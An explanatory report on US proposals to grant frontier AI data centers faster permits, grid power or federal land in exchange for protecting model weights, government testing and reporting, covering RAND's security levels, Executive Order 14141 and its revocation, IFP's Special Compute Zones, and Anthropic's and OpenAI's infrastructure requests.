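# Proposals to trade fast-tracked power and permits for high-security AI data centers

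## What is being traded, and why link electricity to security?

A frontier AI data center, one that can train a model at or near the current state of the art, needs a lot of electricity and often a long list of permits. Governments control part of the supply of both. Several think tanks, AI companies and governments have therefore proposed that the state give these data centers faster permits, faster grid connections or federal land, and that the companies in return protect their models from theft, let the government test them, or report on their work. Most of the proposals come from the United States. President Biden signed an early version as an executive order in January 2025, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, followed with a more ambitious plan for Special Compute Zones.

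The link between electricity and security is economic, and it starts with what a thief gets by copying a model.

### What a thief gains

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers. Training starts with random numbers and adjusts them, using an enormous amount of text, until the model predicts that text well. The finished numbers are called the model's weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

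Running a trained model costs almost nothing compared with training it. In its study of how to protect model weights, the research organization RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. At that price, $78 million would pay for more than eleven trillion words of output. These are 2024 prices, but nobody doubts that training a model costs more than running it.

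A thief also needs chips to run the model and its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND did not consider the architecture much of an obstacle, since an engineer can leave with it memorized and an expert might infer it from the weights. A developer can cut off a customer who uses its model to plan an attack, but it cannot supervise or recall a stolen copy. In a fast-moving field, that copy loses value unless the thief can steal newer models, because it does not provide the means to build the next one.

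### Five levels of protection

People in this debate nearly always use RAND's scale to describe how well a company guards its model weights. The RAND team interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from unpatched software and phishing to bribery and armed break-in, and estimated which attackers could use each one. Each of the resulting security levels, SL1 to SL5, is defined by the kind of attacker a system should be able to stop.

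| Level | Attacker it should stop | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
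| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations of a kind they can run more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations that such states put first |

The levels up to SL3 address attacks by criminals, while SL4 and SL5 address attacks by governments. Most of the policy argument concerns these top two levels, where the scale is also least certain. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND offered its lists of measures as a guide for security teams and said they were not a compliance regime.

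RAND warns that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. This matters for any deal about a data center, because a company can surround the building with guards and still have its model stolen if a less protected copy sits somewhere else.

### Why AI sites wait for electricity and permits

Electricity is a small part of what an AI data center costs, but the wait for it often determines when the site can open. IFP put the capital cost of a data center built around Nvidia's H100 chip at about $45,000 per chip. Spread over four years, that is $11,250 a year, and the electricity to run the chip costs about 5% of that. A company whose chips sit idle waiting for a connection loses roughly twenty dollars of hardware value for every dollar it saves on power, so it will accept a higher electricity price far more readily than a delay.

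The amount of power AI data centers need has also outgrown what a local utility can supply on request. According to IFP, training GPT-4 drew about 30 megawatts, as much as about 25,000 American households. By early 2025, the biggest AI clusters drew around 100 megawatts. Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning a single supercomputer, due as soon as 2028, that would need up to 5 gigawatts, the output of several nuclear plants.

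"Time to power" is developers' term for the time from choosing a site to having enough electricity to run the data center. Much of that time is spent on interconnection, which covers the studies, approvals and equipment needed to connect a data center or a power plant to the grid. If the grid lacks capacity, it also needs new transmission lines, which take ten years each on average, according to IFP. American companies built about 4,000 miles of new line in 2013, but more recently closer to 500 a year. Some developers avoid the grid by building their own power plant on the site, but they then have to wait for gas turbines. GE Vernova, the largest maker, had reportedly sold out its production beyond 2030.

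Data centers also need permits, some of them federal. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, such as leasing out federal land, before taking them, in what is called a NEPA review. An agency can adopt a categorical exclusion, which exempts a class of actions from the full review because they normally have small effects. FAST-41, named after part of a 2015 transport law, is a federal program that coordinates the agencies involved in a large infrastructure project and publishes a timetable for their permits. It does not eliminate any of the reviews.

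These terms suggest limits on what the federal government can trade. NEPA applies to federal actions, so a company that builds on private land with private money and no federal permit may not need a NEPA review. A faster permit also doesn't provide the turbines needed to generate power.

### The argument for the trade

IFP makes the economic case for linking power to security, outlined below. Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* supports the first three steps of that case. Nevo also led the RAND study, so the scale and part of the argument share an author.

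1. A company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or tampers with its model. The rest falls on the public.
2. Security good enough to stop a capable state costs money and slows the company's work.
3. AI companies are racing one another, so a company that pays this cost alone falls behind.
4. All of them want electricity sooner. If the government gives it on condition of strong security, the benefit can cover the cost, and the companies that comply need not lose ground.

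Nevo illustrates the first step with a foreign power that plants a backdoor, a hidden way in, for use in a future war. The damage could be immense, but the company's profits would not suffer in peacetime. On the second step, RAND says SL4 requires much heavier sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below. Some of its experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have authorized access to the weights, which would be a drastic change for a company whose researchers work with them every day.

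The first three steps describe a market failure, in which each company acts sensibly but all of them end up with less security than the country would want. This argument seems sound, but it is at least as good a case for a law requiring every developer to protect its models as it is for a trade. IFP gives further reasons to prefer the trade. The president can offer much of it under existing powers, without waiting for Congress, and the companies get something they badly want. IFP adds that companies lack the expertise to hold off the best state hackers and need help from the intelligence agencies, which is easier to arrange with a willing partner.

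The fourth step is the weakest because the security conditions bind only companies that accept the benefit. A competitor that gets power elsewhere, from its own gas turbines or in a Gulf state with spare energy, avoids the security costs without slowing down. The companies that accepted the deal are then back in the position described in step three. So the benefit has to be worth more than the security costs and hard to get any other way.

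### Do companies not protect their models already?

The obvious objection is that companies will protect property worth hundreds of millions of dollars without being offered anything in return. Nevo concedes that AI companies have strong incentives to protect what they own. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models as a priority in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Even theft by a foreign government could hurt the victim commercially if that government passed the model to a rival company in its own country.

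However, private incentives do not appear to have been enough to make leading developers safe from states as well as from criminals. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, summarized the same report as putting both below SL3. The sourcing is thin, since the two people are unnamed and Reuters could not verify the story. Anthropic also objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

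According to Faisal, Anthropic wrote in an August 2026 risk report that its safeguards did not yet aim to stop sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. It said that every frontier developer, itself included, falls short of that standard. Nevo had found similarly limited security commitments in the policies companies had published by mid-2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI committed to no concrete security benchmark, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

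A company looking after its own property would stop at roughly SL3, which is good protection against criminals and commercial spies but doubtful against governments. That fits the market-failure argument well, but it also fits the simpler explanation that nobody yet knows how to do much better at a bearable cost. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not currently achievable, and Anthropic says it is investing heavily to close its gap. To the extent that companies lack the techniques, offering them early electricity would lead to more effort rather than more protection, at least at first. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser whom Faisal quotes, thinks the companies could already do much more and that the government should require it of them, which is again an argument for a law rather than a trade.

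Known thefts of weights are few, and none of the cases below involves a government taking a frontier model. RAND counted one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently; it cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. In October 2026 intruders twice got into Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reported that the company's investigation found the attackers had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, described the incomplete models as unfinished model weights and said the attackers aimed to steal access to AI models for resale. Investigators blamed the first intrusion on a financially motivated criminal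 group, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. The second came through an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines, so securing Fireworks' own premises would not have blocked it.

Two other episodes are often mentioned alongside these, though neither was a theft of weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labeling firms had exploited a flaw to get an access key. The key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks, but nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That September, US agencies accused six China-based firms of industrial-scale distillation, which involves putting huge numbers of questions to a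 model and training another model on the answers, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported. RAND counts distillation among its 38 routes because it yields a likeness of the original, but guards and isolated networks do nothing against someone who sends questions as an ordinary customer. A secure building is therefore less valuable if a rival can get much of a model's ability through distillation.

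Little can be concluded from the short list of known thefts, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The case for guarding weights against states therefore rests almost entirely on what those states can do and what they would gain, rather than on known losses.

### Three arrangements that people confuse

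The phrase "secure AI data center" turns up in proposals that differ over who owns the building and who pays to protect it.

In a *conditional benefit*, a private company owns and runs the data center. The government grants something the company wants, such as a lease or a quicker permit, and the company must meet security requirements to receive or keep it. The company pays for the security and recovers the cost through the time it saves. IFP's plan works this way, and it is a trade in the strict sense.

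Alternatively, the government can *buy a secure facility for itself*. Nevo proposes that the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy lead the construction of SL5 data centers, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would run them, much as they run the Energy Department's national laboratories. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 uses the phrase "high-security data centers" for facilities serving the military and intelligence agencies. When the public pays, security doesn't put any company behind its competitors, which largely removes the racing problem. But the facility protects only what is inside it, so if a company trains a model at an ordinary site and delivers a copy to the secure one, the original is as exposed as before.

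The government can also offer *faster permitting with no security condition*, shortening reviews for any data center that meets some test of size or importance without requiring it to protect models. There may be good reasons to do this, such as cheaper and quicker construction, but it does not make any model harder to steal. It also weakens the conditional bargain, because a company that can already get the fast permit has no reason to accept a security condition for it.

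## What did the January 2025 executive order ask in return for federal land?

The White House's *Executive Order 14141* (2025) offered AI companies leases of federal land in exchange for commitments. President Biden signed it on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. Section 4 directed the Departments of Defense and Energy to find land for frontier AI data centers, choose companies to build them, and write ten sets of terms into the leases. Four of the ten dealt directly with national security, and the others covered matters such as clean power, the construction timetable and who would pay.

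### From site to lease

The deadlines were very short for projects of this size.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | Defense and Energy each identify at least three sites, if possible |
| March 15, 2025 | The Interior Department identifies other federal land for clean power plants to supply them |
| March 31, 2025 | Defense and Energy invite bids, which close within 30 days |
| June 30, 2025 | The two departments announce winners and set the framework for leases |
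| End of 2025 | Agencies aim to have issued every permit needed for construction |
| January 1, 2026 | Target for starting construction |
| December 31, 2027 | Target for operating at full capacity |

Before any lease was signed, each bidder had to describe the AI training it planned to do at the site and propose "lab-security measures", including rules on which people and materials could enter. The departments would weigh security as one of sixteen criteria, alongside financing, construction experience, labor standards and the effect on competition. The order did not rank these criteria, so the departments could have chosen a well-financed bid with ordinary security, or favored the most secure bids and got more protection than the leases required.

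The winners could then apply for a lease and the federal permits they needed. The departments also had to pick at least one consortium of small or medium-sized organizations, if a qualified one applied and the departments thought this served the public interest.

### What the companies stood to gain

A company would pay fair market value for the land, so the land was not a subsidy. Any real benefit had to come from time saved. Agencies would give the sites priority and assign dedicated staff to their NEPA reviews. The Defense Department would also study the typical environmental effects of AI data centers in advance, so each site's review could build on that work.

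The order directed the departments to favor sites near power plants that had an agreement to connect to the grid but had no buyer for their electricity and had not started construction. A data center that bought such a plant's output could avoid some of the wait for a grid connection. The Energy Department would also ask grid operators where they had spare capacity and what upgrades the sites would need.

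It is hard to tell how much time this would have saved, because part of the help would have gone toward a NEPA review that a company building on private land might never face.

### The security and testing terms

The main security term required companies to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security. The standards had to protect model weights as well as buildings and equipment. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical and security standards for the government, and its AI testing body, the AI Safety Institute, were to choose them. They would consult the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence.

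This term applied to weights "developed, acquired, modified, used, or stored at the site". On a broad reading, a model trained on federal land would stay covered after the company copied it to an ordinary data center. That would have helped with the problem of poorly guarded copies of models held at well-guarded sites. But the order did not spell this out, and a company could have argued that its duty applied only at the site.

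A separate term required the company to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute for "collaborative research and evaluations" of models developed, run or stored at the site, to assess national security and other significant risks. Another clause required companies, where appropriate, to work with the government on recurring assessments of the national security implications of models developed on federal land.

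The third national-security condition required a company to report who was investing in the data center and in the models running there, as far as the government needed this to judge security risks. The company also had to limit the involvement of any person the Secretaries of Defense or Energy objected to on national security grounds. This could have been expensive, because Gulf governments were offering AI companies large amounts of capital at the time, and a company could not know in advance which investors the Secretaries would reject.

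Finally, companies had to help the government use AI for military preparedness and intelligence. This included committing, where appropriate, to give the government access to models developed on the site at market rates or better. A company unwilling to sell to the military would have had trouble agreeing to these terms.

Separately from the leases, Section 4(i) gave the Secretary of Defense until January 14, 2026, to issue regulations protecting the computing hardware at AI sites on Defense land. The Secretary of Energy had to impose substantively the same rules as far as the law allowed. Companies would have to meet the high-impact standards of FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud services for government use. The regulations also had to include penalties, while the order specified none for the lease terms. The deadline for the regulations was two weeks after the target date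 for starting construction, so a company keeping to the schedule would have signed its lease and broken ground before they were due.

### Clean power, costs and competition

The remaining terms had little to do with protecting models, but they would have affected whether a company wanted the deal. The most demanding term concerned electricity. By the time a data center was running, the company had to have procured enough new clean generation to meet its planned needs, matched hour by hour and deliverable to the site. Hourly matching requires clean power in every hour the data center operates. This is much stricter than the usual annual matching, which lets a company run on gas at night and make up for it by buying surplus solar power in summer. The order counted nuclear power as clean, along with fossil fuel plants that capture at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide. Companies also had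 to explore sources such as geothermal power and long-duration storage.

Companies would pay all the costs, including those of any new transmission lines, the agencies' environmental reviews, and the eventual removal of the data center.

Two further requirements served industrial policy. Companies had to plan how to offer startups and small firms, on nondiscriminatory terms, the computing capacity they did not need for frontier training. They also had to buy an appropriate share of their most advanced chips from American factories, or plan to make American-made chips usable in their data centers as soon as practicable.

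### How much the order left undecided

Executive Order 14141 required security standards without naming them or specifying an attacker they had to stop, so its effect depended mostly on which standards were chosen later. A lease could have required either SL2 or SL4 on RAND's scale and complied with the order. There were good reasons not to fix a standard in January 2025, given how much RAND's experts disagreed about the top levels. But companies could not estimate from the order what security would cost them, and the public could not tell what protection it would get.

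The order said the security standards should draw on guidelines written under two earlier executive orders, one from 2021 on cybersecurity and one from October 2023 on AI. President Trump repealed the 2023 order on his first day in office (Shivaram, 2025, *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies*), within a week of the signing of the January 2025 order. NIST could still have used the guidelines it had already written under the 2023 order, but they no longer had presidential backing.

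The testing term was similarly open-ended. A company had to sign a memorandum to "facilitate" joint work, but the order did not specify which version of a model the government would see, whether testing had to come before release, or what would happen if testers found something dangerous. A company could have signed, cooperated slowly and remained in compliance. An Atlantic Council analysis by Will LaRivee described companies as "obligated" to work with government on evaluations. That is correct, but the obligation was to collaborate, and the details would have depended on the memorandum.

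The Secretaries had to include each of the ten lease terms only to the extent that it was consistent with their legal authority and with national defense, national security or the public interest. A Secretary who thought a term harmed the public interest could leave it out. Like most executive orders, this one also says in its closing section that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government in court, so an outside group that wanted stricter security could not have sued for it under the order.

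Mother Jones' *This Late-Breaking Biden Executive Order Could Further Empower the AI Oligarchy* objected mainly to this discretion. It credited Biden with trying to limit the effects of data centers' energy use, but criticized giving up public land when the incoming Trump administration would choose who built on it and where. "Giving up" is a strong term for a lease at market value, under which the company pays to remove the buildings. The objection to discretion still holds, and it applies to the security terms as much as to the choice of builders.

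### Three gaps, according to the Institute for Progress

IFP supported the basic trade and wanted the new administration to replace the order with a stronger one. It identified three gaps.

IFP's first criticism, about speed, was that the order opened federal land without a comprehensive plan for permits or tools for dealing with shortages of equipment, particularly gas turbines. This is only partly fair. The order did set up the advance environmental review and told agencies to look for new categorical exclusions. It also told the Energy Secretary to consider buying transformers and other grid equipment for later resale, to give manufacturers a reason to expand. But IFP was right that the order offered nothing for turbines.

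The clean-power rule was the second gap. IFP expected natural gas to supply much of the power in the near term because the alternatives would take longer to build at scale. Advanced geothermal, for example, was not yet proven at utility scale. The order's timetable supports the objection, since it left two and a half years between choosing the winners and full operation. Even so, removing the rule would not have made the timetable easy to meet, because IFP estimated that an efficient gas plant would take at least three years to build, not counting the wait for turbines. The power plants already planned near the chosen sites may have been the only realistic way to meet the 2027 date.

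The third gap was security. IFP judged the order's requirements insufficient to stop adversaries from stealing important AI technology. IFP wanted protection against the most sophisticated attackers, with the government helping to provide it. Intelligence agencies would advise on threats, test the defenses by attacking them, and screen employees with access to sensitive hardware or information. The order promised security guidelines from the AI Safety Institute but no such help.

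Nobody had chosen the standards yet, so IFP could not know how strong they would be. Its complaint is better understood as an objection that the order set no target for them. If the order had said that the standards must withstand attacks by a capable state, NIST could have worked out the details later and nobody could have weakened the aim.

### What became of the order

Trump had promised to scrap Biden's AI policies, but he did not rescind the order immediately. Two days after Biden signed it, Bloomberg Government's *GOP Sees Opportunity for Trump in Biden's AI and Energy Order* (2025) reported that Republicans thought it matched some of their own goals. Trump soon told reporters, in remarks that Shivaram quoted, "I'd like to see federal lands opened up for data centers." He later said he would not rescind the order, according to CoStar News' *Trump administration offers federal lands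 for data center development* (2025).

The Trump administration kept the plan to use federal land but showed little interest in most of the terms attached to it. In April 2025, the Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) listed 16 possible sites, far more than the three Biden had asked for. It kept the goals of starting construction by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027. The department did not present the request as a step under Biden's order, and instead cited one that Trump had signed on January 23. In discussing possible lease terms, the request said developers might have to bear all costs and liabilities, but did not mention model weights or evaluations. It raised cybersecurity and physical security in a question about the challenges developers might face.

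*Trump Administration Makes Move To Build AI Infrastructure on Federal Lands*, a comparison by the law firm Perkins Coie, called the request "largely consistent" with Biden's order, apart from the missing clean-power rule. That is true of the sites and the dates. The request came too early in the process to show whether the department would have put the security terms into a lease. It put questions to industry but did not invite bids, although Biden's schedule had called for the department to do so a week before the request.

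Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, in Section 4 of the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), or Executive Order 14318. The section does this in one sentence and gives no reason. The new order still directs agencies to offer federal land to data center developers, but it contains no terms on model weights or evaluations.

In a fact sheet explaining the revocation, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House complained of "pages of DEI and climate requirements". Biden's order did contain climate requirements, but it had no section on diversity, equity and inclusion. The closest it came was probably its terms on labor standards and consultation with communities and Tribes. The fact sheet contains no criticism of the security standards or the memorandum with the AI Safety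 Institute, which the administration had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the month before. The White House may have objected to those terms too, or it may not have cared enough to save them. Either way, they were revoked along with the clean-power rule because they were in the same order.

No company appears to have signed a lease under Biden's order. The day after the revocation, the Department of Energy named four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, and said it expected to invite proposals in the coming months (*DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, 2025). It had therefore not yet reached the point of choosing a tenant or negotiating terms. At Savannah River, the South Carolina site, the government did not pick a company to negotiate with until July 2026 (National Nuclear Security Administration,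 *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project*, 2026), more than six months after Biden's order had aimed to have construction under way.

The Defense Department was no further along. The Air Force had been studying possible locations since early 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*, but it did not offer any until October 15, when it made over 3,000 acres on five bases available at fair market value. Breaking Defense called this the department's first concrete step toward the aims of Trump's July order. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* also attributes the offer to Trump's January and July orders, not to Biden's. So no company had to decide whether federal land was worth the security terms, and the fact that the order was short-lived is not evidence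 that companies would have refused them.

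## What bargains have think tanks, AI companies and critics proposed?

The Institute for Progress published the most detailed version of the trade in early 2025, soon after Biden signed his order. It wanted the federal government to set up "Special Compute Zones", regions where companies could quickly build AI training clusters (groups of connected computers working on the same task) of at least 5 gigawatts. Companies would get help with permits, equipment and loans, and would have to protect their models against the most sophisticated attackers. In *Compute in America*, co-author Datta (2025) said that if the government can offer faster and more certain energy development, "it can require adequate security in return."

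AI companies also made infrastructure proposals in the same period, but most offered nothing in return or something other than security.

### How Special Compute Zones would work

A cluster that trains models doesn't have to be near its users, so it can go wherever power is easiest to get. IFP suggested federal land, where local governments have limited control, as well as areas with existing nuclear plants, closing coal plants or good prospects for geothermal power. It counted 74 coal plants due to retire by the end of 2029, with a combined capacity of 35 gigawatts. That would supply seven clusters of the minimum size, while IFP hoped the zones would eventually total tens to hundreds of gigawatts. *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a shorter version of the plan from rebuilding.tech, argues for concentrating the work in a few regions because fewer parties have to agree and several projects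 can share the cost of grid equipment.

A single coordinator, whom IFP called an AI data center czar, would run the program across the Departments of Energy, Defense and the Interior as well as NIST. Because the same person would be responsible for speeding up permits and improving security, it would be harder for one agency to grant the benefits before another had settled the conditions. But if the president judged the coordinator by how fast clusters get built, the coordinator would have a reason to accept weaker security.

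The coordinator would first review available land, looking for unused federal parcels, old energy sites that qualify for an existing Energy Department loan program, and land disturbed by earlier construction, where categorical exclusions are easier to use. IFP also considered having the government buy land under the Atomic Energy Act, by compulsion if necessary. It acknowledged that the act allows such purchases only for its own purposes, which mostly concern nuclear materials and facilities.

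Much of the rest depends on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct parts of the economy for national defense. Under Title I, the president can require suppliers to fill certain orders ahead of all others. IFP wanted this priority to cover gas turbines, transformers and switchgear, as well as components such as the silicon steel in transformer cores. But a priority order moves a customer up the queue without increasing the supply of turbines, so some other buyer, perhaps a utility replacing an old plant, waits longer. The advantage also shrinks as more data centers receive priority.

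Title III of the act lets the president lend money or promise purchases to expand production. IFP wanted loans mainly for new kinds of power plant, such as small modular reactors, which struggle to raise money because their costs are hard to predict. Its example was NuScale, the first company to get US approval for a small reactor design. When NuScale's costs rose, it asked a group of Utah utilities to commit to buying 80% of a planned plant's output instead of 26%, at a price about 50% higher. The utilities declined, and the project collapsed.

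These loans complicate the bargain because the borrower may be a power company, while the security condition has to bind an AI company. The government could make the AI company a party to the contract. It could also make the loan depend on the AI company's security, but then a reactor developer could lose its funding because its customer was careless.

The builders, operators and users of the data centers would all have to secure their supply chains, staff, hardware and networks, so a developer renting the computers could not leave security entirely to the company it rents from. IFP listed existing federal standards as a baseline and conceded that together they would not stop the most sophisticated attackers. The government would fill part of this gap. Besides the threat advice and staff screening already described, intelligence agencies would track equipment shipments and inspect devices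 before they entered the building. National laboratories would research hardware that resists physical tampering.

IFP's program aimed to prevent theft and sabotage. Unlike Biden's order, it did not ask companies to let the government test their models for dangerous abilities. Security agencies would test companies' defenses, but IFP did not name one body to certify that those defenses were good enough.

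### Could the Defense Production Act replace environmental review?

IFP's boldest legal argument is that the same lending power probably lets the government override procedural laws such as NEPA. The president can use the power "without regard to the limitations of existing law", and courts have generally read similar clauses in other statutes as broad permission to override conflicting requirements. An agency could then give data centers a shorter environmental assessment, or waive some NEPA requirements entirely for the most important data centers. IFP added that the government might even override state and local restrictions such as zoning, if necessary.

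IFP conceded that this would be "a break from current practice". Projects under the act have so far had to go through NEPA review, which federal regulations require. The shorter version of the plan omits this caveat and recommends using the clause to waive NEPA for high-priority facilities.

The argument may not save much time, for two reasons. First, the clause applies to lending, so it would presumably not help a company that wanted only a lease and built with its own money. Second, opponents would sue. Datta blames the threat of lawsuits for much of the delay in American permitting, because agencies spend years preparing reviews that will stand up in court. He cites the Cardinal-Hickory Creek transmission line in the Midwest, which entered the approval process in 2014 and had its first approvals by 2020, but litigation delayed its completion until 2024. A waiver based on an untested reading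 of the law would give opponents something new to challenge, leaving investors with the same uncertainty it was meant to remove.

IFP expected judges to defer to the president on national security. It cited the Supreme Court case *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* as a sign that courts may limit the remedies for NEPA violations when security is at stake. That case was about a Navy site built to store nuclear weapons, and a judge might defer less on a commercial data center, even if the military buys some of the models trained there.

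IFP also identified narrower exemptions. In an emergency, an agency could arrange with the White House Council on Environmental Quality to use a substitute for the normal review, as the Defense Department did in 1990 during the Gulf crisis. The Secretary of Defense can exempt a project from the Endangered Species Act on national security grounds. Agencies can also keep the review of a classified proposal secret, which IFP noted would make it harder for opponents to sue. Secrecy seems a poor fit for a commercial data center, since the neighbors would lose their main way of learning how it might affect their air and water.

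New categorical exclusions would be legally safer. Federal agencies used them for more than 99.5% of highway projects in fiscal year 2022. IFP proposed exclusions for early steps that disturb little or no ground, such as design work, test boreholes and ordering parts. The Energy Department could then release part of a loan before the full review was complete. Currently, the developer of a small reactor might have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars before receiving any loan money. Laws with substantive limits, such as the Clean Water Act, would still apply.

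### Precedents for attaching security conditions

The government has often attached security terms to its funding, and IFP gave several examples. Companies that received smart-grid grants under a 2009 program had to carry out cybersecurity plans. A later grant program for grid resilience has a softer requirement, that projects "should be in alignment with" industry and NIST security standards.

The CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes semiconductor factories, is the best precedent. Applicants had to certify that they would not expand certain advanced manufacturing in countries such as China and Russia, and show how they would protect trade secrets and sensitive research. The Commerce Department can demand regular reports on security and take back money from a company that breaks the terms.

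This precedent fits a loan well but a faster permit less well, because the government can reclaim a subsidy but not two years of saved time once the data center is running. It would need some continuing hold on the company, such as a lease it could end or a loan it could call in. The earlier programs also asked for much less, since writing a cybersecurity plan for a factory is a far smaller commitment than promising to keep out a foreign intelligence service's best hackers.

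### What Anthropic asked for

Much of the diagnosis in Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (July 2025) matches IFP's. Anthropic estimated that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity by 2028. It expected to use a 2-gigawatt data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt one in 2028. Since construction could take up to two years, permits would have to be in place by 2026.

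Anthropic's main proposal was to build data centers on federal land. This avoids state and local zoning, a common reason energy projects fail, but triggers NEPA review. Anthropic thought the trade well worth making because the federal government can speed up its own reviews but has little power over a county's. It suggested leasing Defense and Energy Department land for data centers, near other federal land that could host power plants. Agencies would study the typical effects of data centers in advance, and Congress could pass a narrow NEPA exemption for those on federal sites.

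Anthropic also wanted help for utilities to cut the four-to-six-year wait for a grid connection to two or three years. If nothing else worked, the president could use Title I of the Defense Production Act to order a connection for a frontier training site. IFP had wanted to use Title I for equipment, whereas Anthropic treated the connection itself as a service that the government could prioritize. Anthropic acknowledged that this could be operationally and politically difficult.

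In return, Anthropic offered no protection of model weights, no government testing and no reporting. The only security condition in its proposals would apply to suppliers of imported grid equipment, which might contain backdoors. Anthropic did accept that developers should pay for new transmission lines so that the cost was not added to other customers' bills.

Anthropic asked for federal land and faster permits without treating security as a condition for getting them. It has made security commitments elsewhere, so this doesn't mean it is unwilling to protect its models. But if companies expect land and permits without conditions, the government will find it harder to require security in return later.

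### What OpenAI asked for, and what it offered

OpenAI has proposed several exchanges, but none would require it to protect model weights in return for power. In its 2024 infrastructure blueprint, it suggested "AI Economic Zones" in which states would speed up permits for data centers and power plants. In return, according to Data Center Dynamics, part of the computing capacity would go to local use.

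In May 2025, OpenAI replied to the Energy Department's April request for comments on its 16 sites. Park (2025), the company's head of policy for the United States and Canada, asked for standardized permits, simple leases, low-interest loans and purchase guarantees. The letter contains no commitments in return on securing model weights, testing models or reporting. Park also did not promise that OpenAI would bid, and said the company would first consider whether a federal site offered a quicker route to power and equipment.

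OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (September 2025) asked for priority under the Defense Production Act for turbines, transformers and other scarce equipment, and for federal loan guarantees for buying American-made chips. It also supported the SPEED Act, a bipartisan bill to speed up environmental reviews. This time OpenAI made a concrete commitment to work with power companies to use less electricity when demand on the grid peaks. It said it was already using systems that could take training runs offline at short notice, and it encouraged regulators to offer faster grid connections to data centers that reduce their demand in this way.

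This is a conditional benefit, and compliance is easier to check than in a security bargain, because a utility can read a meter to see whether a data center reduced its load, while no meter shows whether a foreign intelligence service has copied a model. Utilities also have their own reason to accept the offer, since it directly addresses the burden that the data center places on the grid.

OpenAI made its fullest request in an October 2025 letter to the White House science office. Axios (2025) covered the letter as the company's policy vision for 2026. In it, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for the country to build 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year, up from the 51 it added in 2024. Lehane wanted quicker NEPA reviews for AI projects on federal land or with federal funding. He also proposed a "Classified Stargate", in which private investors and the government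 would build secure data centers for government AI. These would protect the government's own systems, but OpenAI's commercial models would not move into them.

In a separate part of the letter, Lehane proposed that the government protect companies from liability to encourage them to work voluntarily with CAISI, the government's AI testing body. Congress could, for example, exempt participating companies from state laws on the security and safety of frontier models. Information they shared with CAISI would also be exempt from public records requests.

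OpenAI was therefore willing to trade cooperation with government testers for relief from state law, but it asked for faster permits separately. If Congress granted companies that relief for working with CAISI, they would have less reason to offer the same cooperation for a grid connection. The public could also end up with less oversight overall if the state rules were stricter than the testing that replaced them.

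### Faster permits with no new conditions

Many supporters of faster permitting see no need for a trade. Shortening a review that takes years too long benefits a hospital's data center as much as an AI laboratory's, and extra conditions would use up some of the time saved. In a letter in the record of a November 2025 House hearing, OpenAI (2025) supported legislation to reduce duplicate federal and state reviews and clarify timelines, and said it would keep strong environmental standards.

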